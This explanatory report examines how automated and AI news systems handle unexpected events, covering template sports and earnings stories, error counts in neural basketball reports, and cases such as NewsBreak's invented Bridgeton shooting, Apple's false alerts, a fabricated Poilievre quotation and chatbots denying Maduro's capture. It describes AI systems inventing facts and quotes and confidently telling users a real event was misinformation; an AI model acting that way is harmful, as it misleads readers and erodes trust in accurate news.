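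The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, classes the Morgan report as a "lack of capability or robustness". That seems only partly right, because a system whose data left out the retirement may still have been capable of writing about it. The classification also attributes the failure to the AI, although ESPN had made a person responsible for checking the result.

In 2025, Major League Soccer, the top US men's league, published match reports with a notice that they came from match data and that editorial staff had not reviewed them, according to Front Office Sports' *MLS Publishes Unchecked AI-Generated Game Recaps* (2025). The article doesn't identify an omission like ESPN's. But if a report uses only match data and nobody reads it before publication, it can't include news from outside that data.

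### Profits without a reason

Missing context is harder to spot in business news because readers have not watched the event themselves, as they might have watched a match. Graefe reprints the AP's automated story on Apple's results from January 2015. Profit was $3.06 a share, 18 per cent above analysts' forecast of $2.60, and revenue was $74.6 billion, 11 per cent above their forecast of $67.38 billion. The story gives these figures, Apple's own forecast for the next quarter and the share price, but it does not explain why a company of that size did so much better than analysts expected, or which of its products sold well.

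Graefe is too generous in writing that the story contains "all the facts a journalist is likely to cover". A reporter with ten more minutes would surely have looked for the reason, and Graefe's own list of limitations includes algorithms' inability to establish causes.

The missing reason makes the Apple story less informative, but in other cases it can reverse a story's meaning. Suppose Harrow Bend Brewing reports a profit of 50 cents a share when analysts had forecast 12, but 40 of those cents came from selling an old brewery. A story written from the template would say the company beat expectations, even though its beer business earned only 10 cents a share and fell short. Every number in the story would be correct, but an investor who relied on it would draw the wrong conclusion.

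If the feed has a field for one-off gains, the template can subtract them. But it still can't account for causes that no earnings feed has a field for, and next quarter the cause might be a fire at a rival's bottling plant.

The software can at least detect that an explanation is missing. A profit four times the forecast would get a high rarity score, and the program could send the draft to a reporter with a question about it. *Automated Content Production* describes AP reporters adding quotes from follow-up interviews to some automated earnings stories. It also proposes templates with a marked gap for a coach's quote, which a reporter would get before publication. An earnings template could have a similar gap for the cause of an unusual profit.

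Contests between reporters and software may not measure this difference. In May 2015 the US public broadcaster NPR raced its correspondent Scott Horsley against WordSmith, the program behind the AP's stories, to write a story on the results of the restaurant chain Denny's. Horsley had once been a regular there, so he knew things about the company that no earnings release would contain. But the contest was graded on speed and style (Michigan Public, 2015), neither of which depends on whether a story explains the results.

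### What software can know about what is missing

*Automated Content Production*, by Nicholas Diakopoulos, offers a general explanation for such omissions. Automation works best on routine events, which follow a schedule and known rules, but an event that breaks the routine is often the biggest news of the day. If a stadium roof fell in during a football match, to use the chapter's example, a reporter would drop the match report and start again. The software can't do this because it has no "meta-thinking ability to see holes or gaps" in its data. Diakopoulos concludes that people have to supervise it, and that even recognising an exceptional case takes human judgement.

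This is the reasoning behind the line that automated systems "don't know what they don't know". Range checks and rarity scores are exceptions, as is a fixture list, which lets a program detect that a match has no result. The Norwegian News Agency decided not to automate stories about exceptional matches. Someone had to define "exceptional", but software can apply such a definition without further help.

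The argument is much stronger for events outside the data, and a little probability shows why. Suppose part of the stand roof at Northfield collapses. How much evidence of this does the match record contain? A standard measure, again in bits, is

evidence = log₂( P(record, if the roof fell) ÷ P(record, if it did not) )

If the roof falls after the final whistle, the record is the same as if it had not fallen. The record is therefore equally probable with or without the collapse, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and its logarithm is zero. No method of scoring the record can detect the collapse.

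If a stadium roof falls at half-time, the second half might start 40 minutes late, and a feed with kick-off times would show the delay. Suppose half of all such collapses cause a delay like this, but only one ordinary match in 1,000 has one. The delay is then 500 times as likely after a collapse as in an ordinary match, which is about 9 bits of evidence. But if a roof falls at only one match in a million, the odds are still about 2,000 to 1 against a collapse, since failed floodlights and medical emergencies are much more common. The software should therefore tell an editor that half-time lasted 55 minutes, but it shouldn't give readers a reason for the delay.

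Morgan's farewell was more like the half-time collapse than the later one, because her early exit left a sign of it in the data. If she had played all 90 minutes, the sign would have been much weaker, perhaps only the round number of her appearances.

An early report on StatsMonkey, which NBC Sports Philadelphia quoted, said the program "isn't yet able to capture unexpected events or subtle details". The Roberts story showed that this limit could be overcome for events recorded in the box score. To capture events that the box score doesn't record, the program needs another source of information, because better analysis of the box score can't reveal them.

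### Adding web search

A language model that can search the web has such a source, and in Morgan's case a search would very likely have been enough. Her retirement had been public for three days, so searching for either team's name before the match should have turned it up. Nothing in ESPN's description of its inputs suggests that its system ran such a search.

The program has to run the search even when the match data look normal. If it searches only after an unusual score, it will miss every event that the data don't show, which are the events it needs the search to find. A newsroom could avoid this by requiring a search before every report.

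The model then has to choose among the results. A search for the Wave that weekend would also have returned injury news, ticket offers and previews of the match. Someone at ESPN, or the model itself, would have had to rank the retirement above the 4–1 defeat. Leppänen and colleagues left this judgement about public debate out of their formula. A language model is better equipped for it than their software was, because it was trained on many news stories about famous players retiring. But the model may still not lead with the farewell, particularly if it has been prompted for an account of the goals.

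Timing also limits what a search can find. If the roof at Northfield falls five minutes before the software publishes its report, there may be no page about it yet. Waiting an hour would help, but many newsrooms bought the software to publish quickly.

Web search helps least with the small events that automation was meant to cover. Morgan's retirement was widely reported online because she was famous. For a match in one of Östergötland's lower divisions, Klackspark's hundred-word report may well be the only published account. If the girl who scored ten goals had been about to give up football, the reporter's phone call was the most likely way for the site to find out.

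## Invented facts in AI-written news

When a template lacks a fact, the story appears without it or with the name of the empty slot in its place, as in the Columbus Dispatch's soccer report. A learned text generator, which gets its wording from examples instead of hand-written rules, can also fill the gap with whatever usually appears there in its training text. A story with such a confabulation often reads better than a correct but incomplete one.

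### What usually comes next

When such a generator picks the next word and the data contain nothing on the point, they more or less drop out of the calculation:

P(next word | text so far, data) ≈ P(next word | text so far)

*A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) gives an example from basketball. If the data show that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home but don't name the city, Memphis is a good guess, but it will be wrong if the game was one of the league's occasional games abroad.

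A program can score well on average and still fail on almost every unusual case. If, hypothetically, 98 of every 100 Grizzlies home games were played in Memphis, a program that always wrote the most likely city would be right 98 per cent of the time but wrong about every game played elsewhere. Picking cities at random in proportion to their frequency wouldn't help much. The program would still write "Memphis" for about 98 per cent of the games played elsewhere, and it would also name the wrong city for about 2 per cent of the Memphis games.

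### Twenty errors in a basketball report

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, tested early neural networks for writing text on about 4,900 professionally written reports of games in the NBA, the top North American basketball league. Each report came with a table of the game's statistics, averaging 628 values, and the networks learned from these pairs how to turn a table into a report. For comparison, the researchers also wrote a simple template with an opening sentence about the result, one sentence on each of the six highest scorers and a fixed closing sentence.

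A separate program then extracted statements from each report, for example that the Miami Heat scored 95 points, and checked them against the table. In the template's reports, 99.3 per cent of the extracted statements matched the data, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best network. The checker also made mistakes, since human-written reports scored only about 92 per cent on a separate set of games, but the network still scored far lower.

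The network got more facts wrong than the template, but its wording was closer to a human sports reporter's. It scored 14.5 on BLEU, which measures how closely a text's wording overlaps with what a human wrote, while the template scored 6.8.

One of the network's reports said that the Utah Jazz beat the Houston Rockets 117–91 in Salt Lake City. A few sentences later, it said that the Rockets had out-rebounded the Rockets 49 to 49 and had won "in front of their home crowd". Nothing in the statistics supported this last phrase, and Wiseman and colleagues suggest that the network wrote it because it was likely in that position.

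Thomson and Reiter later counted such errors by hand in 21 reports, seven from Wiseman and colleagues' system and seven from each of two newer ones. Three paid annotators who followed basketball checked every report, using whatever websites they liked. An error counted if most of them agreed on it. The annotators found 418 errors, or about 20 per report. The reports averaged 289 words, so there was about one error every 14 or 15 words.

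| Kind of error | Number found |
|---|---|
| Wrong number | 184 |
| Wrong name, place or day | 105 |
| Wrong word, such as "strong" for a weak first half | 80 |
| Misleading context | 19 |
| Impossible or too slow to check | 6 |
| Other | 3 |
| Annotators disagreed on the kind | 21 |

The newest system averaged 15 errors per report and the other two between 20 and 21, although the comparison is rough because each system wrote about different games. Thomson and Reiter thought that publishable sports stories would almost certainly need to average fewer than one error each, and preferably only one in every ten stories.

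Many of the errors came from gaps in the data. The tables gave the points for each quarter but not the half-time score. Human reporters like to include that score, so the networks did too. One wrongly wrote that the Toronto Raptors had outscored the Heat 64–52 in the first half. Adding two quarters would have given the right score, but the network produced a plausible one instead. Another report credited a player with 37 points over his last two games when he had scored 33. The system had no data on the earlier game.

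Thomson and Reiter marked only statements that were false in the real world, so their total of 418 is not quite a count of confabulations. It excludes cases where a network invented a team's next opponent and happened to be right, and it includes numbers that the network misread from the table. Their choice makes sense for measuring the accuracy of what readers get. But for a newsroom deciding whether to trust the software, a lucky invention is also a warning, because the same process will soon produce a false one.

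Learned generators invented facts about these games even though nothing suggests the games were unusual, so inventions can occur without an unanticipated event. But such an event makes an invented fact more likely to be false, as when the Grizzlies play a home game abroad.

The networks were tiny by today's standards, and their error rates should not be applied to current language models, which hardly ever make errors such as writing that a team outrebounded itself. But newer models still invent facts, some of which have appeared in real news.

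### A shooting that never happened

In December 2023 NewsBreak, then the most downloaded news app in the United States, published a story headlined "Christmas Day Tragedy Strikes Bridgeton, New Jersey". It opened with the claim that the town's celebrations "were tragically cut short this year", according to FOX 29's *AI-generated story about deadly Christmas shooting is fake, South Jersey police warn*. In the story, a resident had died of multiple gunshot wounds in a home on West Broad Street and the Cumberland County Prosecutor's Office was investigating, New Jersey 101.5 reported. Bridgeton's police said in a statement, reprinted by Boing Boing (2024), that nothing similar had happened there "even in recent memory".

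Reuters investigated NewsBreak the following June, and papers including The Japan Times (2024) published the findings. In The Standard's version, *Top news app in US has Chinese origins and writes fiction*, NewsBreak blamed "the content source", a website called findplace.xyz. The website's operators did not answer Reuters, so it isn't clear what information the software had.

Someone may have asked a language model for local news from Bridgeton and given it nothing to report. That would fit the story's details, since most reports of a fatal shooting include a street, a description of the wounds and an investigating office, and a model could supply all of these without any information about what had happened in the town that week. This is only a guess, and a garbled report of a real shooting somewhere else would also explain the story.

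Either way, the error wasn't a response to an unanticipated event in Bridgeton, because there was no event. If NewsBreak's account is right, the story it received was false input that looked valid, like the election clerk's 4,120 votes.

The input did have one flaw that software could have caught. Reuters dates the story to Christmas Eve, so NewsBreak published a report of a Christmas Day killing before Christmas Day. The story stayed up for four days. A rule that held back any story about an event dated in the future would have stopped it, along with Quakebot's report of a 2025 earthquake.

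### Facts attached to the wrong people

In 2024, the local news site Hoodline falsely reported that the district attorney of San Mateo County, California, was facing trial for murder. Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* (2024) credits a Bluesky user with an explanation that seems convincing. The district attorney's office had posted on X about a murder case, and the post began with the defendant's name. When the account name and the post were run together, the text read "San Mateo County District Attorney" followed immediately by the defendant's name.

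In ordinary news text, a title directly before a name almost always belongs to that person. The software followed this very reliable pattern of words even though it conflicted with the pattern of events, since district attorneys announce murder charges all the time and almost never face them. The simple account of learned generators, that they write what usually follows, needs qualification because the words that usually follow can describe something that almost never happens.

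Hoodline's error was a misreading of a routine post, not a failure to cope with a surprise. The surprising event appeared only in the finished story, in which a prosecutor's own office charged them with murder. A rarity score like the ones in baseball software could have flagged that event in the story, but would have been no use on the original post. Looking up the district attorney's name would also have caught the error, because the district attorney was Stephen Wagstaffe and the story named someone else.

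A template would probably have avoided the error, because the account name and the text of the post would have come from separate fields. But no template could have turned a free-form post into a story.

Similar mix-ups happen at established newspapers. McClatchy, the chain that owns the Sacramento Bee, uses a tool called the Content Scaling Agent to rewrite its reporters' stories for different audiences. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that staff had been told the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026 the Bee used it for an article about several women's allegations of sexual assault against a congressman, and one sentence conflated different women's experiences. The reporters who wrote the original story had reviewed the article and missed the error.

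Even if McClatchy's description of the tool is nearly true, such an error could still occur. Every detail in the sentence may have come from the reporters' own work, but the sentence changed who had said it or lived through it. A check that looks for each detail somewhere in the source would pass the sentence. McClatchy gave a milder account, saying that an editor thought it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. The paper removed the line without publishing a correction.

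### Alerts that ran ahead of the news

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for the iPhone, shortened news alerts and combined them into a single notification. In November 2024 it reduced a New York Times alert about Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". The BBC could not verify the screenshot of the summary, which came from a journalist at the investigative site ProPublica. Willison (2024) identifies the journalist as Ken Schwencke, who had written Quakebot a decade earlier.

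Three of the false alerts have something in common:

| What had happened | What the alert read |
|---|---|
| The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu's arrest | "Netanyahu arrested" |
| The darts player Luke Littler had won his semi-final | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" |
| The US Senate was still considering Marco Rubio and Pam Bondi for cabinet posts | Both "confirmed" |

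Each alert reported an expected outcome as though it had already happened. The Littler alert went out on 3 January 2025, hours before the final, according to BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. Littler won that evening, but the alert had no support when people read it. The "confirmed" alert came in mid-January, while hearings were still going on, according to The Blaze's *Apple's AI-generated news sent out misinformation about Pete Hegseth*.

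The model may have filled in the usual outcome. If so, the Netanyahu alert is the best candidate for an error caused by an unusual event. Stories about arrest warrants often go on to report an arrest, but this warrant was for a sitting prime minister and came from a court with no police force of its own. The model may instead have shortened "arrest warrant" by dropping a word. The published alerts don't show which explanation is right. Errors in the other direction, such as an alert saying that a champion had yet to play the final they had already won, would support the second explanation, but people are much less likely to post screenshots of them.

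Other false alerts don't fit this pattern. In December 2024 an alert read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the healthcare executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. Another alert reported that "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay, apparently because of a BBC story about the Brazilian player Joao Lucas Reis da Silva. Nadal is Spanish, so the name didn't match the description. These errors look more like Hoodline's, in which a real fact was attached to the wrong person, although the model may have produced Nadal's name because it often appears near the words "tennis player".

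The alerts also mixed false items with accurate ones. The other two items in the Mangione alert were accurate, as were the other two in the Littler alert. The Nadal alert correctly listed Littler's final against Michael van Gerwen as still to come, so on the same day some people received an alert that Littler had won and others received one that he had yet to play. Comparing each claimed result with a fixture list would have caught the false one, because the final had not started.

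This evidence may not apply to AI in general. Willison understood that the summaries came from a model with three billion parameters, the numbers set during training. That is small enough to run on a phone, and the leading models are far larger. The task was also harder than it looks. A news alert is already a condensed story, and Apple's software condensed it again until the summary's accuracy depended on a single word, such as "warrant" or "semi-final".

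The BBC complained in December. Apple replied in January by promising to make the role of AI clearer, which did not satisfy its critics. An alert summarising the Washington Post then included the confirmations and, according to Futurism's *Poisoned Apple*, a false claim that Fox News had fired Pete Hegseth, the nominee for defence secretary. The Post's technology columnist, Geoffrey Fowler, wrote that the summary "got every fact wrong". The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported that Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps that week.

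The suspension was the broadest form of deferral, since it stopped accurate summaries as well as inaccurate ones. This may have been the only option if Apple couldn't tell which alerts were likely to be wrong. The summaries returned later in 2025 with the iPhone software iOS 26. Users who turn them on first see a red warning that "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines", according to 9to5Mac. Each notification also has a footer naming Apple Intelligence. Like Quakebot's note, the footer is the same every time. 9to5Mac assumed that Apple had improved the model too, but noted that the company had explained little about what had changed.

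### A summary in quotation marks

On 14 April 2026 the New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as calling members of parliament who had left his party for the governing Liberals "turncoats" who "should resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow". *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) describes how a reader searched Poilievre's speeches from March, when he had supposedly made the remark, and couldn't find it. The Times corrected the article on 1 May.

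A Times spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like transcribed quotations. The remark was the tool's own summary, presented as a transcript. The Times wouldn't name the tool, and its account doesn't make clear whether the tool processed the video or only text about it.

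The case is therefore a reason for caution about web search, which can supply facts that a match feed lacks. The tool searched and found a relevant source, but it invented words for Poilievre when it turned that source into text. Watching the linked video would have shown that he hadn't said them.

The corrected article quotes an April speech in which Poilievre said that constituents "should be able to petition to throw them out" when a member switches parties. The editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), says he did not call anyone a turncoat in that speech. The tool changed the substance of his position as well as the wording. He had proposed a right for voters, but in the invented version he demanded immediate resignations, which is roughly what anyone would expect an angry party leader to say about defectors.

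The politics behind the story were unusual. The syndicated version of the same article, *Carney seals a majority and remakes Canada's Liberal Party* (Stevis-Gridneff, 2026), said that Canadian politicians switch parties fairly often, but that so many switches in a few months, helping to turn a minority government into a majority, were extremely rare. However, nothing links the error to the unusual politics. A tool that presents summaries as transcripts could do the same with a speech about road repairs. The input was therefore probably ordinary, and the fault was in presenting the output as a transcript.

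Direct quotations are hard for a language model because only one wording is correct. Most other sentences in a news story can be reworded and remain true, but a plausible paraphrase presented as a quotation is false, however well it captures the speaker's views.

### Scandals of another kind

Many of the best-known AI scandals in journalism have no bearing on how software handles unanticipated events. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) lists several in which the problem was who wrote the text. The Mississippi Free Press published a column by a fake author and became suspicious only when the name on the invoice didn't match. The Australian site Crikey withdrew articles because their writer had used ChatGPT during editing, against its rules. Hoodline belongs in this group as well as among the misreadings, because Gazetteer SF's *Hoodline using AI to generate news stories and journalist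 profiles* found that it also used AI to make up profiles of journalists. These cases involve deception or broken rules, and the articles could have been entirely accurate.

Other scandals involved invented facts, but again no unusual event. In 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list with made-up books by real authors. The list is good evidence that language models confabulate, but summer reading is a predictable subject, so the list doesn't show how they handle unexpected events.

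Counts of incidents tend to combine invented facts with other problems. Reuters found at least 40 instances since 2021 in which NewsBreak's use of AI tools had affected communities, but that total includes stories under fictitious bylines and material copied from competitors as well as false reports.

### Errors that look like news

The template in Wiseman and colleagues' experiment also produced invented facts. Every report ended with the same sentence, saying that one team would next play at home against the Dallas Mavericks and the other would travel to play the Bulls. Anyone who read two reports in a row would have noticed, but the checking program looked mainly for statistics and seems to have skipped this sentence, which would explain how the template still scored 99.3 per cent.

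The learned systems also named teams' next opponents without having any data on them. A sentence about the Phoenix Suns' next game looked as though it came from the fixture list, and a reader had to look up the fixture to find the error. Such inventions are harder to spot than a template's faults, which repeat word for word or leave stray characters such as square brackets, because an invented sentence uses the same phrases as a true one.

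Even people paid to find such errors miss many of them. Thomson and Reiter required their annotators to pass a test by finding at least 70 per cent of the known errors in a report. Of the 18 people who signed up, ten made no effort and four tried but failed. The three who did the main work were good at it, but for 42 of the 184 wrong numbers, one of the three marked no error. Wrong words were harder to find, because judging whether a first half was "strong" takes more thought than comparing a number with a table. For 27 of the 80 wrong words, one annotator marked no error.

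Software was no better. When Thomson and Reiter ran an extended version of Wiseman and colleagues' checking program on the same reports, it found only 34 per cent of the wrong numbers and 39 per cent of the wrong names. It couldn't detect the other kinds of error. Developers had been reporting scores above 90 per cent on such checks, which probably made their systems look much more accurate than they were.

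A dramatic invented fact gives readers a reason to check it. Techdirt's writer, who lives in San Mateo County, read the Hoodline story closely because a murder charge against a district attorney would have been enormous local news. The writer had not noticed the small "AI" label next to the byline.

Errors in routine details are harder to spot. Food to Power, a food bank in Colorado, told Reuters that it had to turn people away three times in early 2024 because NewsBreak had given the wrong times for its food distributions. In Pennsylvania, the charity Harvest912 complained about two stories announcing a 24-hour foot-care clinic for homeless people that it wasn't holding. NewsBreak said the articles about the charities were based on incorrect information on some of the charities' web pages, so the software may not have invented anything. But readers had little reason to question a food bank's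 distribution times, and some learned they were wrong only when they arrived.

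## How chatbots answer questions about events after their training

Chatbots can also get the news wrong by denying something that happened. On Saturday 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the technology magazine Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Wired used the free, default versions of the first three because most people use those. Perplexity is a search service that advertises "accurate, trusted, and real-time answers". Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces the main results.

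ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." It said Maduro was still in power and suggested that sensational headlines or social media misinformation had confused the user, or that the user had mistaken sanctions and criminal charges for military action. Perplexity called the question's premise "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and said Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". It attributed any sensational claims to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

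Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake, according to *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models. Wired had asked him what went wrong with the other two chatbots. Wired wrote that ChatGPT "did not course-correct", which suggests that one of the successful chatbots also started badly but then recovered.

Training text from before the raid can't support a statement about who was in power that morning, so ChatGPT's answer was a confabulation, as was its theory of how the user had become confused. Perplexity's answer came closer to a novelty flag, because the phrase "as of late 2025" let a careful reader see that the information was old. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate for that reason. This seems generous, since the answer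 also stated, without a date, that "there has been no invasion of Venezuela" that led to Maduro's capture.

Either chatbot could have declined to answer. One Slashdot reader commented that nobody would have complained about the answer "I don't know about recent events". A confident denial is worse than no answer because, as CJR points out, it may persuade people who have read accurate news that someone has manipulated them.

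### Old training data or a missing search

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024, more than 15 months before the raid. The CJR article, from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, disputes this explanation. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the Tow Center asked it the same question on 5 January. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in the two days between the wrong and correct answers. The Tow Center blamed "inconsistent decisions about when to activate Web search tools", which it called a product defect.

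Wired's own results support the Tow Center. Two of the four chatbots answered correctly, even though every language model has a training cutoff. ChatGPT needed to search because of its cutoff, but the cutoff doesn't explain why it failed to do so.

Marcus inferred instead that OpenAI had patched ChatGPT, because he found that it no longer made the mistake a couple of hours after the first reports. He thinks AI companies employ large numbers of people to correct such errors one at a time, because the models have no stable picture of the world to revise. Readers on Slashdot also got up-to-date answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot that afternoon.

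A patch is possible, but so is ordinary variation in when ChatGPT searches. In That Howling Infinite's blog post *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026) is weak evidence against a patch, because it describes a conversation in April in which ChatGPT still denied the capture. Asking the same version the question dozens of times within an hour would distinguish the two explanations. If some answers were right and others wrong, the cause would be variation. None of the accounts describes anyone doing this on 3 January.

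Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that something about the wording or context led the system to use less computing power on the question, so the answer may have come from outdated data. Dwyer's remark leaves open whether the surprising nature of the event caused the bad answer. It did if the system was reacting to the claim that the United States had captured a president, but the flag could also have been a reaction to something else, such as how the question reached the system. In that case, the same thing could have happened with a question about the weather.

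### How a chatbot decides whether to search

Searching the web costs computing power and makes the user wait, so most chatbots don't do it for every question. OpenAI's marketing promises that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask". AI companies don't publish their search routing in detail, and CJR notes that it varies between platforms and probably changes all the time. In outline, though, it has to work something like this:

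1. The user sends a question, and the system adds context such as the earlier conversation.
2. A router, which can be a separate program or the language model itself, estimates whether the answer requires anything newer than the training data. Words such as "today" or "latest" presumably make a search more likely.
3. If the router chooses to search, the system sends off search terms, fetches some of the pages it finds and adds them to the prompt.
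4. The model writes an answer from the prompt and its training.

Wired's question was hard for the second step. As Slashdot reproduces it, the question contained no date or word such as "today", and it was phrased like a history question. A model can explain without searching why the United States invaded Panama in 1989 and captured its leader, Manuel Noriega. A router that relied on the question's form could easily have classed the two invasions together.

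The third step can also fail if the search returns old pages, as may have happened with Perplexity's answer. Its reference to late 2025 shows that the system had fairly recent information, but a proper search that morning would have found news reports of the raid.

### Improbable truths and false premises

Wired's question also looked like a trick question. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a similar question from a 2026 test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Russia had shelled a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv in June, and accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. The testers asked chatbots, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Both questions ask for the reason behind a recent attack and assume that it happened as described, so the wording doesn't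 reveal which premise is true.

A little probability shows what a chatbot could still infer from being asked:

odds that it happened = odds beforehand × (how often people ask if it happened ÷ how often people ask if it did not)

Suppose the odds of US forces capturing Maduro in the months after the training cutoff were 1 to 2,000. Suppose also that 50,000 people would ask about it on the morning after a real capture, but only five, confused or testing the chatbot, would ask on a morning without one. The question is then 10,000 times as common if the capture happened, so being asked it raises the odds to 5 to 1 in favour. These numbers are invented, but people ask about real events far more often than imaginary ones, so the question alone is good evidence that something has happened.

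A language model may well have learned the opposite. For the years its training text covers well, a question that contradicts the text usually has a false premise, and developers want the model to reject it. If the model treats a question about this morning's events the same way, the odds that the premise is true stay at 1 to 2,000 or fall, and denying it looks safe.

The mistake is to treat the absence of reports as evidence. Text that ends in September 2024 would be the same whether or not US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, so it contains no evidence either way. The same is true of a football match record if the stadium roof falls after the final whistle. Perplexity's answer cited a lack of credible reporting, which would have been a good argument only if the system had just searched for such reporting.

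The low odds can also prevent the search that would correct them. A sensible router would search when

chance that the event is real × cost of a wrong answer > cost of a search

If a wrong answer is as bad as 1,000 wasted searches, a 1 in 2,000 chance of a wrong answer gives an expected loss of half a search, so the router doesn't search. If the odds are 5 to 1 that the answer will be wrong, the expected loss is more than 800 searches, so the router should search. No company has published such a rule, but any router that takes plausibility into account will tend to skip the search for very surprising events, when a search is most needed.

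### What models rely on when they don't know

Two papers from autumn 2026 show models judging claims by their plausibility. In the first, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), the researchers needed a model that knew nothing specific about the claims it would judge. They asked it about 20 events and excluded the 12 it had reliable knowledge of. They then showed it 800 AI-generated false claims about the other eight and asked for a verdict on each and the basis for it. The table covers a random sample of 240.

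| Basis the model gave | Claims |
|---|---|
| General knowledge of the topic | 122 |
| No reliable basis | 108 |
| Resemblance to a known conspiracy theory | 9 |
| Specific facts from training | 1 |

The paper's example of general knowledge is that the World Economic Forum does not implant microchips, which is an excellent reason to reject even a recent claim that it does. General knowledge also suggests that the United States does not seize foreign presidents from their capitals, but rejecting the news on that basis on 3 January would have been a mistake.

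The 108 claims with no reliable basis are more encouraging, because in 45 per cent of cases the model reported that it had no basis. ChatGPT's answer about Maduro included no such admission. However, the researchers had asked for a basis and offered "no basis" as one of four options, which people don't do when they ask a chatbot about the news. A model's account of its own reasons may also be wrong.

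The second paper, *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), describes a model that classified videos by their content alone. It labelled a genuine video of a construction accident as fake because it rated impalement on a steel reinforcing bar "highly improbable". The researchers concluded that this method may disadvantage rare but real events.

The same kind of doubt worked well on a video that supposedly showed an asteroid hitting the moon. The model reasoned that such an event would be major news worldwide. The system then searched for reports, found no credible ones and correctly called the video fake. A lack of reports is nearly conclusive evidence against an asteroid strike, but it means very little for an accident on a building site, which may never make the news. The capture of a president would also be reported worldwide, so a search on 3 January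 would have settled the question in seconds.

### A false earthquake that a search turned up

Searching can also make an answer worse, as when ChatGPT drew lessons from a Malibu earthquake that never happened. Stanley and colleagues chose the real Malibu earthquake for their study because many people had felt it and it had received some news coverage. They gave three prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI and Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, and analysed 201 lines of answers.

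Asked about lessons from the earthquake, ChatGPT described damage to Malibu Pier and to homes around Point Dume, and credited ShakeAlert with giving residents crucial seconds of warning. It also cited the survival of a concrete beach house as a lesson of the earthquake. The house was real, but it had survived the Palisades wildfire rather than an earthquake.

The sources for this prompt partly explain the mixture. Stanley and colleagues list the Baltimore Examiner and a Los Angeles Times story about the 2025 wildfires as ChatGPT's sources. They also show the false article, which has what may be an AI-generated photo. It dates the earthquake to 15 March 2024 and describes landslides and structural damage on the coast. The earthquake therefore came from false input that looked valid, but the model seems to have added the fire on its own. Looking up the date in the USGS earthquake catalogue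 would have shown that the article was false.

The prompt's wording made a large difference. The prompt with the date and magnitude led the chatbots to news reports and USGS data about the real earthquake. The third prompt asked for general advice on dealing with an earthquake, and the answers were highly accurate because that advice doesn't depend on any particular event. The vague prompt was the risky one, and it is probably the most natural, since few people who have just felt an earthquake know its magnitude.

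ChatGPT denied a widely reported raid in one test and accepted an earthquake that had never happened in another. The tests used different versions of ChatGPT, but the contrast is a reason not to describe chatbots as simply too sceptical or too gullible about recent news. Their answers depend a lot on which pages, if any, the system gives the model.

### How often chatbots are wrong, and how often they decline

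The largest international measurement of how common such errors are is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They asked 30 core questions, and some added local ones. They collected the answers from the free versions between 24 May and 10 June 2025, according to Search Engine Journal. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for those weeks, so the chatbots had better access to reliable news than usual.

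The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, with serious faults in 31 per cent of answers, and 20 per cent had major accuracy problems. EBU (2025) reported that Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. On the BBC's questions, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent since an earlier BBC study, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

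The 45 per cent includes answers that were true but badly sourced, so it is not an error rate, though people often quote it as one. The 20 per cent is closer to an error rate, but it combines invented details with outdated ones, and only the outdated ones clearly result from events after training. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* describes a chatbot that still named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO more than seven months after Mark Rutte took over in October 2024. The change was not improbable and NATO had announced it well in advance, but the chatbot gave the old answer, as a template does when nobody has updated it.

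The chatbots declined to answer only 0.5 per cent of the questions, or about 15 in 3,000, according to Heise's *European Broadcasting Union*. A fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, so there must have been hundreds of questions that the chatbots would have done better to decline.

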